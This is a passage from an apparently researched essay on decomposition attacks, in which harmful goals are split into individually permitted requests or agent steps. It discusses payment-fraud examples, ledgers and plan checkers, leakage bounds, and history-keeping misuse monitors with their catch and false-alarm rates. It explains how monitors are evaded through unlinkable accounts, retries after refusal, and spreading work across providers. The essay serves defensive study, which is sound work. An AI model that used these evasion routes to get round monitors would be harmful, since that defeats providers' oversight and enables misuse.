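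The company can give the whole plan to a checker that has no tools and can only block an action or call the accountant. Giving it to every executor would bring back the leaks that routing is meant to prevent. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes a similar check, a single checkpoint for all of a company's agents that has access to their shared history and decides on each action just before it takes effect. In its example, information derived from payroll data leaves the company through individually ordinary steps.

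For payments, the checker needs to know who did what to which supplier, when, for how much, and where the account number came from, but not the text of the email or the contract. A complete list of payments is still an example of the aggregation problem, so only a few people, and no ordinary executor, should be able to read it.

### Comparing the remedies

A company can look at the job as a whole before, during or after the work:

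| Remedy | New bank details, then payment | Five payments of 9,600 euros | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the plan before splitting it | Caught if both are in one plan | Caught if all five are in one plan | Misses steps that come later |
| Let subtasks inherit the plan's class | The payment goes to the accountant | All five go to the accountant | Harmless steps go there too |
| Keep a shared ledger | Caught, even across jobs, if a rule covers it | Stopped at the second payment | Someone must choose the rules and totals |
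| Check the combined result | Caught before the money leaves only if the payment waits | The same | Too late for anything irreversible |

Classifying the plan adds one check per job, and it is the only remedy that can stop a bad job before any step runs. It suits planners that write the whole plan in advance, as in SPA. A planner that decides as it goes, as in FIDES, would have to resubmit the plan whenever it adds a step that moves money or releases information.

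With inheritance, each subtask takes on the plan's risk class when the planner hands it out. The company could limit inheritance to subtasks that change something or send something out, and let lookups keep their own class.

The ledger has to reserve each amount on approval, as with a budget shared among subagents, or two simultaneous requests could both pass. Someone also has to decide which payments to add together. A total for each payee misses a thief who uses five accounts. A limit of 10,000 euros a day for the whole company would stop work on any day with twenty bills of 600 euros. A total for each invoice catches one invoice split across five accounts, but misses five invoices for 9,600 euros each. Keeping several totals at once takes little computation, and a thief then has to stay under the limit on all of them.

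Checking the combined result is most useful for reports, since the planner can hold a report back until somebody has read it as a whole. It also works for payments if the bank executes them overnight. Accountants have long made a similar check after the fact by comparing the books with the stock and the money in the bank.

For the supplier job, the company should classify the plan by risk, give the same risk class to every step that takes an action, and keep the ledger to catch danger spread across separate jobs. It can do this because every payment leaves through its own bank account. The provider of a public model has a harder task because users can combine the model's answers wherever they like.

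### Many permitted answers

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that two models together wrote deliberately vulnerable code in 43 percent of attempts, while neither model alone did so in more than about 3 percent. Those models are long out of date, but the result is still evidence against certifying a model as safe by testing it in isolation.

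Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe the person behind such misuse as an inferential adversary. A jailbreaker tries to make the model produce a forbidden answer. An inferential adversary asks only permitted questions and works out the forbidden answer from the replies, so a filter that checks each reply has nothing to find. Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak by the attacker's confidence in the right answer before (*p*) and after (*p′*) the conversation:

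$$\text{leakage} = p' \log \frac{p'}{p}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 percent counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still knows almost nothing.

Suppose a provider can keep the expected leak from any single answer below ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* answers then leak at most

$$k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j,$$

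where $D_j$ measures how much answer *j* depends on the earlier ones, given what the attacker already believed. If the answers are independent in this sense, the sum is zero and the limit is *kε*.

They also give a simple mechanism that meets the limit for single answers by returning a blank at random. Suppose the provider will tolerate a total leak of 0.5 over 100 independent answers, so ε is 0.005, and the most revealing answer would leak 0.25. The provider can then give a real answer with probability 0.005/0.25, or one time in 50. Honest users would get 2 percent of the usefulness they had before on every request the mechanism covers.

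A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance that depends mainly on how far the user's subject is from the nearest dangerous one. A historian would lose little and a virologist a great deal, which is roughly what happened to Fable's users. No provider could apply the formula exactly, because the worst-case leak depends on what every possible attacker already believes, but it still gives a sense of scale. If someone uses ten accounts to get 1,000 answers instead of 100, the limit on the total leak rises from 0.5 to 5.

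### Monitors that keep a history

According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, misuse reports from AI companies show that harm is often invisible in any single request. Researchers have therefore built monitors that take earlier requests into account. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) built a lightweight monitor that tracks requests within one conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring a user across conversations.

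One monitor scores every request a user makes and keeps up to 30 with the highest scores, however old they are, so that newer harmless requests don't push suspicious ones out of view. A language model reads those together and judges whether the user has a harmful goal. This takes one extra model call per request. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one rose from 71 to 86 percent, where guessing would give 50. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 76 to 79 percent.

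The monitor would perform worse in use than those averages suggest. When the researchers set it to catch 90 percent of harmful cases, only 13 to 19 percent of its flags were correct. Judging requests one by one was far worse, with under 2 percent of flags correct when only one in 100 requests was harmful. Flags this unreliable may justify reviewing an account, but not banning it.

The 2026 monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues works across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then places the request in a cluster with similar ones from all users, and if a cluster collects enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together. About 99 percent of requests never get that far and suffer almost no delay. The researchers hid their hacking exercises among harmless conversations:

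| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With history | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With history | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | With history | 85% | 4.3% |

Using history roughly halves the false alarms at the same detection rate, and the monitor also intervenes about 30 percent earlier in an attack. But a monitor that refuses 4.3 percent of harmless conversations would refuse 43,000 out of every million, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one in 100. The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

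Six testers who could see the monitor's scores attacked it for two months. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for one try variants of the same text from several accounts. The testers found that ambiguous requests stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms, which led to design changes. A monitor's memory is also limited by how long the provider keeps records, and Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for only 30 days.

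### Work spread across accounts and providers

Clustering works if fragments of the same job resemble each other. *TwinGate* (2026) goes further by comparing the purpose of each request with that of earlier requests, whoever sent them. It is meant for traffic that nobody can trace to users, and it outperformed earlier monitors in its developers' tests.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that no such monitor can be relied on if attackers can use accounts that the provider can't connect. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a dangerous whole. They may belong to three strangers with honest reasons, or to one attacker who will put the pieces together on their own computer. The provider receives the same requests in the same order in both cases, so any rule based on those requests must either refuse the strangers or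 serve the attacker. A better classifier doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the monitor understands every request perfectly.

The provider has a chance if honest people who need such pieces use long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can then be strict with new accounts. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears once attackers can try again after a refusal. At any low rate of false alarms, their chance of success approaches certainty with repeated attempts.

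The test of the theory used 91 tasks that models refuse and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of functionality. To count as usable, a monitor could refuse at most 1 percent of those honest requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. All ten policies tested either failed to stop the attacks or refused too much. On kinds of task the monitors had not seen before, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all succeeded by the second.

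This problem is harder to solve when the subtasks are spread across companies. If someone divides a job between two providers, neither has the full set of requests, however long it keeps its records. Subtasks run on a model on the person's own computer leave no record with any provider. Providers can't classify the overall plan or check the combined result, because they never receive either one. A shared ledger would require competing companies to pool their customers' requests, which would create a large collection of private data.

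Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs evidence or controls beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, barriers to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Opening many accounts already takes some effort, and Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could one day draw on the identity checks that banks must do. Stricter checks would also exclude people without the right identity documents and deprive others of anonymity they have good reasons to want. Use is easiest to control where the last step has to go through an institution. For example, the thief with five invoices still needs the company's bank to pay them, and the bank can add up the payments regardless of which models wrote the emails.
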